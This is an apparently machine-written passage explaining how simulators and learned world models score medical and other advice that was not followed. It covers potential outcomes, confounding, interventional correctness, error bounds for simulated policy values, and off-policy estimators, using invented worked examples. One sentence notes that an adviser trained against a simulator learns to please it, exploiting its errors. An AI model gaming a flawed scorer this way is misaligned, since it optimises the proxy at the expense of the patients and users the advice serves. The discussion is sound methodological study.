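# Simulators and learned world models as scorers of advice that was not taken

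## How a simulator scores an option that was not taken

Counterfactual scoring grades a piece of advice by comparing the outcome of following it with the outcome of an alternative, when at least one of those outcomes never happened. A missing outcome can come from a simulator, which is any program that takes a situation and an option and returns a predicted outcome. Researchers build programs that simulate hospital patients, economies and epidemics, and use them to judge and train advisers.

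Suppose an adviser recommends drug A, but the doctor gives drug B and the patient recovers. The recovery shows only what happened with drug B, so it doesn't prove the advice wrong. The patient might have recovered on drug A too, perhaps sooner, or might have died on it. Even if the patient would have died on drug A, the advice could have been sound when the adviser gave it. If drug A cures nine in ten such patients and drug B five in ten (invented figures), then A was the better recommendation, and this patient was one of the few whom B cures and A does not.

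Following the advice also leaves the outcomes of the alternatives unseen. Suppose the doctor gives drug A and the patient recovers. Nobody sees what would have happened with drug B or with no drug. Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) illustrates this with two imaginary patients. Hera receives a heart transplant and is alive five days later, but would have been alive without it. Zeus receives one and dies, but would have lived without it. Readers know what would have happened without the transplants only because the book stipulates it. On a real ward, a series of patients like Hera would look like successes for the transplant, even though it made no difference to their survival.

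### The empty cell

An *adviser* is a person or AI system that recommends an option to someone who decides. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an option to each situation, and both advisers and doctors can have one. A *potential outcome*, which some authors call a "counterfactual outcome", is the outcome a case would have under a given option, whether or not anyone carries that option out. A case with two options therefore has two potential outcomes. An *untaken option* is one that was available in the case but that nobody carried out. Its potential outcome is not observed, as the table shows for the two versions of the drug case.

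| What the doctor does | Outcome under drug A (recommended) | Outcome under drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Gives drug B, against the advice | *empty* | recovery |
| Gives drug A, as advised | recovery | *empty* |

Each row is one case, with an empty cell for the outcome of the option not taken. Collecting more patients adds rows, but each new row has an empty cell too.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, used the term "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" for the fact that nobody can observe both responses on the same unit. He emphasized "observe" because people can still know something about the response they did not see. For example, flicking a light switch on and off shows both outcomes for the same moment only if you assume that the room is otherwise the same from one second to the next. If the bulb had been flickering on its own, the inference would be unreliable. Holland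 called reliance on such sameness the scientific solution. His statistical solution compares average responses between units exposed to one treatment and units exposed to the alternative, without determining the effect on any single unit.

He also insisted that an effect is always relative to another cause. A scorer of advice therefore has to state what the advice is being compared with. Drug A may work better than no treatment but worse than drug B, so a recommendation to take drug A can score well or badly depending on which comparison the scorer chose.

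The table depends on two further assumptions. The first is that a case's outcome does not depend on what other cases receive. Hernán and Robins give contagious disease and education as examples of where this fails. It can also easily fail for an adviser with many clients, because a side road that is quick for one driver becomes slow if the adviser sends ten thousand drivers down it. The second is that each option has a single version. If Zeus would survive a transplant by one surgeon but die after a transplant by another, "the outcome under a transplant" has no definite value. Looser advice, such as "exercise more" or "negotiate", can be followed in far more ways than advice that specifies a drug and a dose.

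### From a filled cell to a score

To fill the empty cell, someone sets the simulator to the patient's recorded state, enters drug A and runs the program forward to a predicted outcome. Most useful simulators contain a random element, because similar patients fare differently, so the user repeats the run many times. Laudy (2026), in *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, writes the operation as

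$$\hat{Y}(d) = S(x, d, u),$$

where $x$ stands for the recorded features of the case, $d$ for the option, $u$ for a random draw and $S$ for the simulator. Averaging over many draws gives the expected outcome under $d$. The score of the advice is the average for the recommended option minus the average for the comparison.

Suppose a doctor is advised to use drug A but gives drug B, and the patient does well. If the simulated patient recovers in 820 of 1,000 runs on drug A and 740 of 1,000 runs on drug B, the advice still gets a modest positive score of 0.82 − 0.74 = +0.08.

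A second way to compute the score is to subtract the real outcome of the option taken from the simulated outcome of the option not taken. Here that gives 0.82 − 1 = −0.18. Had the patient died, it would have given 0.82 − 0 = +0.82. This method uses something that actually happened, but it makes the score depend on chance in a single patient's outcome. Over many similar patients, the score averages out to the same +0.08, provided that 74% of them recover on drug B. That condition may not hold, because the patients to whom doctors chose to give drug B may differ from the rest in ways that no record shows. This problem is called *confounding* and is the subject of the next section.

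Either number can serve as a training reward. The adviser, now an AI system, recommends an option for a recorded case. The simulator returns outcomes for that option and for the comparison, and training makes recommendations with a high difference more likely. Training subtracts the same amount from every recommendation within a single case, so the comparison doesn't change which one scores highest. The comparison is useful across cases because it gives the adviser almost no reward, as it should, when a patient would recover under any option.

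The appeal is obvious: a trainer can score thousands of options without touching a patient. The drawback is that the adviser is now learning to please the simulator, errors included, which is why later sections deal with the exploitation of those errors and with audits that carry out some options for real. (A simulator in this role could fairly go by the name "counterfactual oracle", but the phrase also names a different proposal by Stuart Armstrong, which Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe: a question-answering AI that receives a score only on the occasions when its answer goes unread.)

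### Where the predictions come from

Simulators differ most in the source of their behaviour.

A *mechanistic* simulator follows rules that its builders wrote from their knowledge of the system. For example, in the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of human physiology, a user can start from the state of a septic patient, enter a treatment and read off the vital signs that follow. According to *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026), earlier assessments of Pulse consisted of comparing its outputs with values from the medical literature and with expert opinion. A mechanistic simulator relies on what Holland calls the scientific solution. It assumes that the same physiology holds in this patient as in the patients and experiments that the rules came from.

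A *learned world model* gets its behaviour from data. In *Medical world models*, a review of such systems in medicine, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) express the idea as $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the probability of the patient's next state given the present state and the action taken. A model of hospital trajectories fits this to large numbers of patient records. The state may be a compressed summary of laboratory values, diagnoses, medications and history. To score drug A, the user enters the patient's state and the drug, draws a next state, feeds that state back in and repeats until the run reaches an endpoint such as discharge or death. Liu and colleagues warn that errors can build up along the way, so long runs are less trustworthy than short ones. They also point out that a model can generate realistic patient histories without having learned how actions change them. This second problem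 is the main concern when scoring advice, because a realistic history on drug A is of little use if the model would have produced much the same history on drug B.

The third source is a *language model* prompted to predict what follows. The prompt might contain the patient's notes, a line stating that the doctor started drug A, and a request for the next day's entry; a second prompt changes drug A to drug B. This method requires no equations or model fitted to hospital records, so it can also be used where neither exists, such as to predict how a customer or a voter would respond. Laudy treats language models as one candidate engine among others and cites work in which they reproduced patterns in survey answers, along with a large study that put their accuracy in predicting individuals at about 0.75. These results are encouraging, but this kind of accuracy measures agreement with responses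 that people actually gave. It does not automatically carry over to the responses they would have given under another option, and Laudy states that a model built from observational patterns may have learned associations but not the effects of interventions.

Liu and colleagues describe hybrid simulators that combine known mechanisms with learned parts. A *digital twin* is a simulator set up to represent one particular patient, machine or system and to predict its response to interventions. The term refers to what the simulator represents, so a digital twin can be mechanistic, learned or hybrid.

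### Cases like this one, and this very case

Two questions hide in "what would have happened on drug A?" One asks how patients like this one do, on average, on A compared with B. The other asks what would have happened to this very patient. In symbols, with $Y(A)$ and $Y(B)$ for the two potential outcomes and $x$ for the recorded features, the average question concerns

$$E[\,Y(A) - Y(B) \mid x\,]$$

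and the individual question concerns $Y(A) - Y(B)$ for one person. Statisticians call the two quantities the conditional average treatment effect and the individual treatment effect. Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" and "Individual Treatment Effects*," complains that methods sold as estimating the individual effect mostly estimate the average one, and shows that the two can differ even in sign. Nor does the individual effect have to be one fixed number. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) allows it to vary for the same person from one repetition of a study to another, and notes that even its average over repetitions may differ between two people with identical recorded features.

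Hernán and Robins consider an extended family of twenty people, including Zeus. Ten would die if all of them had a transplant, and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero. But the transplant would change the outcome for twelve of them, killing six and saving six.

Even good data can leave open how many people a treatment helps and how many it harms. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) describes a group in which 49% recover with treatment and 21% without. Let $b$ be the share who recover only if treated and $h$ the share who recover only if untreated. The difference between the recovery rates is $b - h$, or 28%. Those harmed by treatment are all among the 21% who recover untreated, so $h$ lies between 0 and 21%, and $b$ between 28% and 49%. Even a very large experiment would not narrow these ranges, so the treatment might harm nobody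 or about one patient in five.

Running a simulator for both drugs with the same random draw $u$ and subtracting the outcomes still gives an individual effect. But that effect depends on how the program links a patient's outcome on one drug to the same patient's outcome on the other, and Laudy shows that data cannot determine this link. Two simulators could both match the real recovery rates on A and on B, even though in one the same patients recover on both drugs and in the other mostly different patients do. No comparison with observed outcomes could tell them apart.

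Training an adviser requires answering the average question, because the adviser has only the recorded features when it makes a recommendation. The best it can do is recommend the option with the better expected outcome among cases that share those features. Dawid and Senn point out that any other rule using the same information yields fewer recoveries. In their example, the best strategy is to treat everyone, and 49% then recover, whatever the true value of $h$.

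Mueller and Pearl (2022) disagree in *Personalized Decision Making*. If 10% of patients in a trial die on the drug and 10% die on placebo, the drug may do nothing, or it may save a tenth of patients and kill another tenth. If it also relieves pain, a patient in mild discomfort would care a great deal which is true. Mueller and Pearl show that combining a trial with records of what people chose for themselves can narrow the possible ranges for the shares saved and killed. In their invented data, 49% of men in the trial recover with the drug and 21% recover without it. Outside the trial, 70% of men choose the drug, and the recovery rate is 70% both for those who take it and for those who don't. They derive from these figures that the drug saves 49% of men and kills 21%.

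The arithmetic is right, but it can be interpreted without individual counterfactuals. Choosers make up 70% of the men and 70% of them recover on the drug, which accounts for all of the 49% who recover in the trial's drug arm. So the avoiders must all die if treated. The same sum for the untreated arm shows that the choosers must all die without the drug. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*," make essentially this reply. Once the analyst includes the patient's own inclination as a feature of the case, ordinary averages are enough to detect the harm and identify whom it falls on. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, when the two sources of data can be properly combined, the two approaches detect harm in exactly the same situations. The practical lesson for an adviser is to record what the doctor or patient was inclined to do before hearing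 the advice, and to give the simulator that feature too. In the invented data, 70% of the men recover if each follows his inclination, against 49% if all of them take the drug.

The remaining disagreement is about values. Someone may hold that killing a patient who would have lived is worse than failing to save one who would have died, and that view contradicts no theorem. But Sarvet and Stensrud observe in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) that when the outcome is death, a policy optimized on individual counterfactuals will in general let more people die than one optimized on averages.

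Trainers sometimes run both options on the same random draw to reduce noise in their estimates. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) relates the average effect to a difference in expected reward between two actions, and the individual effect to a difference in realized reward under shared randomness. The mean of the individual effects is the average effect. If good luck raises both outcomes together, subtracting one from the other in each run cancels much of the noise, so the trainer needs fewer runs and doesn't have to assume that the pairing is true of any real patient.

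The appropriate standard for this use is what Cornish and colleagues call *interventional correctness*. It requires that, for essentially every starting state and sequence of actions, the simulator's distribution of outcomes equal the distribution that would result from carrying out those actions. A simulator can meet this standard and be good enough for choosing a policy even if it can't predict the path of any single patient.

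## What theory says records can prove about a simulator

A classical result in causal inference shows that records alone can't establish that a simulator correctly predicts the effects of interventions, however many records there are. People usually check a simulator by running it on old cases and comparing its predictions with what happened. This is easy to do because hospitals and companies hold large records of past decisions.

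Cornish and colleagues state the property formally. Let $x_0$ be the recorded starting state of a case and $a_{1:T}$ a sequence of $T$ actions. Write $X_{1:T}(a_{1:T})$ for the real course of events under those actions and $\hat{X}_{1:T}(x_0, a_{1:T})$ for the simulated one. The simulator is interventionally correct if

$$\text{Law}\big[\hat{X}_{1:T}(x_0, a_{1:T})\big] = \text{Law}\big[X_{1:T}(a_{1:T}) \mid X_0 = x_0\big]$$

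for every sequence of actions and essentially every starting state, where "Law" means probability distribution. A simulator with this property also gives the right distribution for policies that choose each action after seeing how the case has gone so far. Planners need this, since few doctors fix a whole course of treatment on the first day.

If people did something other than $a_{1:T}$ in some share of past cases, however small, then even unlimited records do not determine how cases would turn out under $a_{1:T}$, unless one adds an assumption about how the records arose. Cornish and colleagues do not claim this theorem is new, but they think people who build digital twins know it less well than people who work on causal inference.

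The proof constructs a second world that would produce the same records as the first. Nothing changes for patients who were given drug A. For patients who were given something else, the outcome they would have had on drug A is different. For instance, all of them would have died on it (or, if they would all have died in the first world, all of them would have lived). Nobody observed these outcomes, so the records stay the same, but the share of patients who would survive if everyone took drug A changes. A simulator that is correct in one world is therefore wrong in the other, and a test that uses only the records must give the same result in both.

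### Two worlds with the same records

An invented example shows how much damage this can do. Half the patients are severe cases and half are mild. Doctors treat all the severe cases, of whom 60% survive, and none of the mild cases, of whom 80% survive. The records show treatment and survival but not severity.

| | What the doctors did | World 1, other option | World 2, other option |
|---|---|---|---|
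| Severe half | treated, 60% survive | untreated, 30% would survive | untreated, 70% would survive |
| Mild half | did not treat, 80% survive | treated, 90% would survive | treated, 70% would survive |
| **Survival if doctors treat everyone** | *not observed* | 75% | 65% |
| **Survival if doctors treat no one** | *not observed* | 55% | 75% |

The bottom rows are averages of the two halves, so treating everyone in world 1 gives (60 + 90)/2 = 75%. The records are identical in both worlds, but an adviser should recommend treatment for every patient in world 1 and for none in world 2.

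Treatment raises survival by 20 percentage points in world 1 and lowers it by 10 in world 2. Directly comparing treated with untreated patients gives the wrong answer in both worlds, because it suggests that treatment lowers survival by 20 points (60% against 80%). Severity is the confounder, since it affected both the doctors' choices and the patients' chances of survival.

A simulator that predicts 60% survival for anyone treated and 80% for anyone untreated matches these records perfectly but is also wrong in both worlds. The correct simulator for world 1 predicts 75% and 55%, so comparing it with the records would make it look 15 points too high with treatment and 25 points too low without. Cornish and colleagues describe the same reversal for a simulated car. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but makes one with old pads skid. Drivers with old pads know this and brake gently.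 Because the data don't include the age of the pads, a simulator that accurately models only cars with new pads looks correct, and one that accurately models the whole fleet looks faulty.

This also affects an adviser who joins a case late. In world 1, a correct simulator predicts 75% survival on treatment for a patient of unknown severity. But if the doctor has already chosen to treat, the patient must be severe, and the true figure is 60%. Cornish and colleagues point out that a simulator can meet their definition and still mispredict a patient's future when a better-informed doctor chose the earlier treatments. One remedy is to treat those earlier treatments as part of the starting state and judge the simulator on what follows.

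A better learning method would not help. The true effect is +20 points in world 1 and −10 in world 2, so any single estimate is at least 15 points off in one of them. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for systems of yes/no variables. Error there is the share of interventions whose result a learned model gets wrong. For any method that learns only from observation, the expected error in the worst case is at least half the disagreement between the two most different models that fit the data. More observations can lower this minimum by covering situations that hadn't come up yet, but they can't cover situations that arise only through an intervention.

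Testing on held-out data, the standard check for a learned model, does not reveal the problem either. Khanzadeh and colleagues trained image networks on 60,000 pictures of three handwritten digits, in which the colour of the ink tracked the size of the number. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited single digits, the networks disagreed with labels based on the digits' shapes 26% of the time. Labels based on ink colour disagreed with the shape-based labels equally often. A learned world model that predicts held-out patient histories perfectly could have the same fault.

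Records can still rule out some of a simulator's predictions. In the example, survival if everyone were treated must lie between 30% and 80% whatever the confounding, so a prediction of 85% would be wrong. A later section describes tests that use such bounds.

### What would make the records sufficient

Certifying a simulator from data requires knowing something about how people made the choices or about the system itself. Cornish and colleagues discuss randomized choices, fully recorded reasons and deterministic mechanisms.

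**Randomization** works because a coin flip doesn't depend on anything about the patient. If it decides who gets treatment, the treated and untreated groups differ only by chance, and the outcomes in one group can stand in for the missing outcomes in the other. In the example, a trial would find about 75% against 55% in world 1, and 65% against 75% in world 2. With 100 patients in each arm, picking the world that better fits the results would be right about 99 times in 100.

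How far this extends to advice depends on the stakes. An adviser that suggests study plans can let a coin decide between two of them, but nobody will do that with an amputation. Long courses of action are hard too. Interventional correctness covers every sequence of actions, and two options at each of ten steps already make 1,024 sequences, so each would get about a thousandth of the patients. (Audits that randomize only some cases have a section of their own later.)

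A randomized trial can show that effect estimates drawn from ordinary records are wrong, but it can't confirm that they are right, to within a chosen margin, for every type of patient. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2025) proves this limit. A large error could sit in a group so narrow that the trial almost certainly includes nobody from it. As a result, a test that approves bad estimates at most 5% of the time also approves good ones at most 5% of the time. Assuming that the error changes smoothly from one patient to similar ones avoids this problem. The result concerns effects that vary from patient to patient, so a trial can still check the average effect over everyone in it, or over a few broad groups.

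One can also choose the most informative experiments instead of random ones. Khanzadeh and colleagues' procedure starts with all the candidate models that fit the observations. It runs an intervention on which they disagree, discards those that predicted the result wrongly, and repeats until no allowed intervention separates the survivors. If the true model was among the candidates, every survivor is then correct for all allowed interventions, including those nobody ran. For the image networks, this took 13.6 edits per picture on average. The guarantee can fail if the true model was not among the candidates. When a network bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, the certificates for that unit could be worthless without any warning, and twenty extra random interventions refuted 69% of them. The procedure also has to query one system repeatedly from the same state, which is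 easy with a network but impossible with a patient.

Most analyses of existing records assume **fully recorded reasons**. In medicine, according to *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024), this means that the data capture all the information clinicians use to choose treatments. Taufiq gives the example of a drug that causes weight gain only in patients with a certain enzyme. Prescribers see the lab reports and give the drug only to patients with the enzyme, but the lab reports never reach the dataset. Anyone analysing the data would wrongly conclude that the drug causes weight gain in general.

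Even records that include the reasons for each decision need *coverage*, which is the extent to which they contain cases where someone took the option in a similar situation. In the two-worlds example, adding severity to the records would remove the confounding but leave the question open, because every severe patient received treatment and no mild patient did. Taufiq therefore separately assumes that the old policy had some chance of taking any action the new one might take.

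These two requirements are in tension. If the recorded facts fully determine the doctor's choice, similar patients always get the same option and there is no coverage. Coverage therefore requires that something outside the record influence the choice, and that factor must not otherwise affect the outcome. Which drug the pharmacy had in stock could be such a factor.

The assumption is most plausible when a program makes the choices, with some random variation, and logs everything it used to make them. It is much less plausible when a person decides whether to follow advice. A doctor who overrides a recommendation has often noticed something about the patient that isn't in the chart, so a comparison between patients whose doctors followed the advice and patients whose doctors overrode it can easily be confounded in the way the assumption rules out.

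A milder assumption is that hidden factors influence the choice only up to some limit, which gives a range of possible effects instead of a single number. Taufiq warns that it can be impossible to verify the limit from the records. Fawkes and colleagues show that a trial can prove a limit too low but can't establish that it is high enough without further assumptions.

With a **deterministic mechanism**, the recorded state and the action together fix the next state exactly. No hidden factor can further affect the outcome, so it doesn't matter why anyone chose as they did. Cornish and colleagues prove this and consider the assumption reasonable in some low-level physics and engineering settings. However, it has to hold for the state as recorded. Even if a human body were perfectly predictable from a complete description, a chart with a few dozen measurements is not a complete description. The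 records must also cover the action being scored, because knowing that a mechanism is deterministic isn't enough to predict the effect of an action nobody has tried. Little advice meets the determinism condition. Some advice about software does, but there one can usually run both versions instead of using a simulator.

### Checking each option separately

Laudy's 2026 framework, presented in a single-author preprint, measures the simulator's accuracy on each option. It compares predictions for treatment with the outcomes of treated patients, and predictions for no treatment with the outcomes of untreated patients.

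Laudy arranges the checks in five levels, numbered 0 to 4. Level 0 compares the overall distribution of outcomes for each option, level 1 does the same within groups of similar people, and level 2 compares predictions with each person's observed outcome. Level 3 compares the simulated treatment effect with the effect found in a randomized trial or a credible substitute. Level 4 consists of stress tests. If outcomes lie between $a$ and $b$, and the simulated and real cumulative distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere for each option, then the simulated average effect is off by at most $2\varepsilon(b-a)$. For example, if the simulated survival rate is off by at most 3 percentage points for each option, the difference between the options is off by at most 6 points.

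He concludes that levels 0 to 3 can validate average effects "to arbitrary precision", both overall and for groups. That is too strong unless the data come from a trial. In the two-worlds example, the simulator that predicts 60% and 80% has no error at level 0, yet in world 1 it estimates the treatment effect as −20 points when the true effect is +20. The level 0 check measures survival among the patients doctors chose to treat, while the bound requires the survival rate if all patients were treated. Level 3 would expose the mistake because it brings in randomization. For narrow groups, the theorem of Fawkes and colleagues limits what even level 3 can detect.

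Even the best trial leaves some questions open. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes three levels of causal information: observational, interventional and counterfactual. The higher levels determine the lower ones. An example of an interventional question is what would happen if a shop doubled its prices. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) explains that sales data alone isn't enough to answer it, because customers would react to the new price. The joint distribution of one person's two potential outcomes belongs to the counterfactual level. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) cites a theorem that this level can almost never be recovered from observational data alone.

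As the previous section explained, data cannot determine the link between a person's two outcomes. Statisticians call this link the *copula*, and an example of Laudy's shows how much can depend on it. Outcomes average 6 with treatment and 5 without, both with variance 4. If $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's two outcomes, the variance of the individual effects is

$$4 + 4 - 2\rho\sqrt{4 \cdot 4} = 8 - 8\rho.$$

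With normally distributed outcomes, a simulator with $\rho = 0.9$ gives individual effects a variance of 0.8 and implies that 87% of people benefit. One with $\rho = -0.5$ gives a variance of 12 and implies that 61% do. The average effect is 1 in both, so a claim that the treatment harms 39% of those who take it depends entirely on the assumed value of $\rho$.

Language-model simulators make it easy to overlook the dependence between the outcomes of two options. If the model is called separately for each option, the outcomes are linked only by the description in the prompt. Asking for both outcomes in one prompt or fixing the random seed adds a link, but Laudy stresses that this imposes a dependence without providing evidence that it matches the real one.

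### Carrying accuracy over to the other option

Suppose that a simulator does well on the option people took. Trusting it on the untaken option requires a further assumption, which Laudy writes as

$$\text{error on the other option} \le \varepsilon + \delta,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error on the option already checked and $\delta$ is an *extrapolation penalty* that may differ between types of case. The checks measure $\varepsilon$. Nothing in the records of the first option measures $\delta$, and Laudy acknowledges that the assumption can fail silently.

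The previous section's simulator gave drug A an advantage of 0.08 over drug B. If its error is at most 0.03 on each drug, the advantage could be wrong by up to 0.06 and would still be positive. If drug A is the untested one and carries a penalty of 0.10, the possible error rises to 0.16 and the sign of the advantage becomes uncertain.

Laudy expects the penalty to be small when the options are alike, such as two doses of one drug, when the simulator uses the same internal model for both, and when the validation data include some cases of each. He expects it to be large when a treatment is new to the simulator, when the options work through different mechanisms, such as a drug and a behavioural programme, or when the data cover only one of them. These guidelines are sensible but don't guard against confounding. The two-worlds records contain plenty of cases of each option, yet the simulator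 that matches them is 40 points off in world 1.

The penalty tends to be largest for advice that would change the most. Adjusting a dose within the range doctors already use stays close to the evidence, but there are few real outcomes for treatments they rarely use.

Laudy proposes comparing the simulator's errors on the two options, since a large gap suggests that accuracy does not carry over. Another diagnostic is to check whether the simulator performs differently on two conditions with the same true outcomes, such as two identical placebos. The most informative diagnostic is to compare its treatment effect with the one from a randomized trial. If the simulator predicts observed outcomes well but gets the treatment effect wrong, that would be direct evidence that $\delta$ matters. According to Laudy, no simulator based on a language model has yet passed the full set of checks for a specific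 causal question.

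## How simulator errors enter the estimated value of advice

Off-policy evaluation uses records made under one policy to estimate how well another would do. For example, a hospital may want to know how many patients would recover if its doctors followed a new adviser, but have records only from doctors who never consulted it. One approach is to fit a simulator to the records and run the adviser's policy inside it. The simulator's errors then carry over into the estimate, and they can grow quickly when a case involves many decisions.

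### Running the new policy inside a simulator

When each case involves a single decision, the analyst first fits a function $\hat R(s,a)$ that predicts the outcome of option $a$ for a patient in state $s$. For each recorded patient, the analyst then looks up what the new policy would recommend and reads off the predicted outcome. The average of these predictions is the estimated value of the policy:

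$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_i)\,\hat R(s_i,a),$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the new policy recommends $a$ in state $s$. This is the *direct method*, which Sun, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *When is Off-Policy Evaluation (Reward Modeling) Useful in Contextual Bandits?*, count among the most popular approaches. Its errors pass straight through. If the simulator overrates drug A by 10 points and the policy recommends A to everyone, the estimate is 10 points too high.

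Most treatment takes several decisions, and each one changes the patient's state. The analyst then also fits $\hat P(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that the next state is $s'$. For a course of $H$ steps, numbered from 0, the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards:

$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,\hat V_{h+1}(s'), \qquad \hat V_h(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\hat Q_h(s,a),$$

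with $\hat V_H = 0$. In words, the value of giving a drug today is today's predicted outcome plus the average predicted value of tomorrow's state. Averaging $\hat V_0$ over the patients' starting states gives the value of the policy. If there are too many states to add up, the analyst can run many random courses through the simulator and average their totals.

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that value estimates from a fitted model vary little from one set of records to another, but their bias is hard to measure. If the fitted functions can't represent the real system, the estimate is wrong by an amount that generally can't be determined from the data.

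### How one-step errors add up

The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh first proved in 2002, bounds the error in a simulator's estimate of a policy's value in terms of the simulator's error in single steps.

Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the simulator gets the rewards exactly right, and its distribution over next states is off by at most $e$ in *total variation*, meaning that its probability for any next-step event is off by at most $e$. If $e = 0.02$ and the simulator gives a patient a 30% chance of being in intensive care tomorrow, the true chance is between 28% and 32%.

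Now imagine following a real patient for $h$ steps and letting the simulator take over from there. If it takes over at the start, the result is the simulated value, and if it never takes over, the result is the real value. Delaying the handover by one step replaces one simulated transition with a real one. The total error is therefore a sum of one-step errors, which CS 6789's *Homework 2*, from a university course on the foundations of reinforcement learning, sets as an exercise:

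$$V^\pi - \hat V^\pi = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} E\Big[\,E_{s' \sim P}\,\hat V_{h+1}(s') - E_{s' \sim \hat P}\,\hat V_{h+1}(s')\Big].$$

The outer average runs over the states and actions that the policy really reaches at step $h$. After that step, $H-1-h$ steps remain, so the future reward lies between 0 and $H-1-h$. Misplacing a share $e$ of the probability can change its average by at most $e(H-1-h)$. Adding up the steps gives

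$$|V^\pi - \hat V^\pi| \le e\,\big[(H-1) + (H-2) + \dots + 0\big] = e\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

For $e = 0.02$, the possible error is 0.9 out of 10 when $H = 10$, and 8.7 out of 30 when $H = 30$. Tripling the length of the case makes the possible error almost ten times as large, because an early mistake affects every later step.

Errors in the rewards are milder, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. If each predicted reward is off by at most 0.02, the total is off by at most 0.2 over ten steps and 0.6 over thirty. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) similarly distinguishes *response error*, where the simulator mispredicts how people in a given state respond, from *state-displacement error*, where it puts the wrong share of people in that state. Of the two, state-displacement error is the one that builds up over time.

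The simple bound is too pessimistic for long cases. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) points out that it keeps adding new errors even after the real and simulated courses have completely diverged. The paper instead tracks the overlap between the two courses. At least a share $1-e$ of the overlap remains after each step, so at least $(1-e)^t$ remains after $t$ steps. With $e = 0.02$, this lowers the bound from 0.9 to 0.85 at ten steps, from 8.7 to 7.3 at thirty, and from 99 to 57 at a hundred. The simple bound gives almost no information at a hundred steps, because the error could not exceed 100 anyway.

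Lobel and Parr give a case that reaches the tighter bound, so nobody can improve on it without knowing more about the errors. In a medical version of that case, real patients stay well permanently, but the simulator moves 2% of them at every step into a state that earns no reward and that they never leave. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from training simulators differently rather than from better analysis of the gap.

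Actual errors can still be far below the limit. The lemma uses the largest one-step error in any situation, but only errors in situations that the policy reaches affect the estimate. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that averages over those situations. If the simulator is off by 0.02 in a tenth of them at each step and exact in the rest, the thirty-step limit falls from 8.7 to 0.87.

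The effect of an error also depends on which states the simulator mixes up. If it sends too many patients to one ward and too few to another, the estimate doesn't change as long as patients do equally well in both. An overestimate at one step can cancel an underestimate at the next, but this is unreliable, because a simulator that slightly overestimates a drug's benefit repeats the error every day that the policy prescribes it.

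### Reweighting real outcomes

*Importance weighting* avoids the simulator altogether. The analyst looks for patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done, and gives more weight to those whose treatment was unusual. If $\pi_0(a \mid s)$ is the probability that past doctors chose option $a$ in state $s$, the weight is

$$\rho = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}.$$

Suppose the new policy always recommends drug A, and doctors gave it to a fifth of similar patients. Each patient on A gets a weight $\rho$ of 5, and everyone else gets a weight of 0. Averaging $\rho$ times the outcome over all the records gives, on average, the correct mean outcome under the new policy, without a model of how the illness develops. For a treatment with several steps, the analyst multiplies the weights of the steps.

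This requires coverage, which means that past doctors must have had some chance of choosing any option the new policy might take. Formally, $\pi_0(a \mid s) = 0$ must imply $\pi(a \mid s) = 0$. If coverage fails, the weighted average leaves out the missing options, which is equivalent to assigning them an outcome of zero.

Meeting the condition isn't enough in practice. Suppose doctors had an 80% chance at each step of choosing what the new policy recommends. Of 10,000 recorded patients, about 1,070 would match the policy for ten steps, but only about 12 would match it for thirty. Each of those 12 would have a weight of roughly 800, so a single death could change the estimate by several percentage points. If doctors agreed with the policy only half the time, fewer than one patient in a billion would match it for thirty steps. Jiang and Li note that the variance of importance weighting easily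 grows exponentially with the number of steps.

The past probabilities are often unknown too. *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (2018) estimates them from the same records. If the model of past choices has the right form, this works with enough data and can give lower variance than using the true probabilities. One reason is that the estimates reflect how often doctors actually chose each option in these records, including chance variation.

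Poor coverage also harms the direct method, but less visibly. Aouali (2026) explains in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* that when there are many options and many of them rarely appear in the records, outcome models extrapolate and become biased, while weighting suffers from high variance. An analyst who uses weights can see that the estimate depends on only 12 patients, whereas the direct method gives an estimate without such a warning, even if nobody ever took the option.

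Fitting many outcome models and checking where their predictions differ can reveal the problem. Sun and colleagues do this to forecast which policies a given set of records can be used to evaluate. Differing predictions point to a shortage of similar cases, which more records could fix. If the predictions are similar but each model predicts a wide range of outcomes, more informative measurements would help more than additional records.

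### Correcting the simulator with observed cases

The *doubly robust estimator* starts from the simulated score and corrects it with weighted outcomes from real patients. For a single decision it is the average over the records of

$$\hat V(s) + \rho\,\big(r - \hat R(s,a)\big),$$

where $r$ is the patient's real outcome and $\hat V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\hat R(s,a)$ is the direct method's score. The term in brackets is the simulator's error on the option that the patient actually received.

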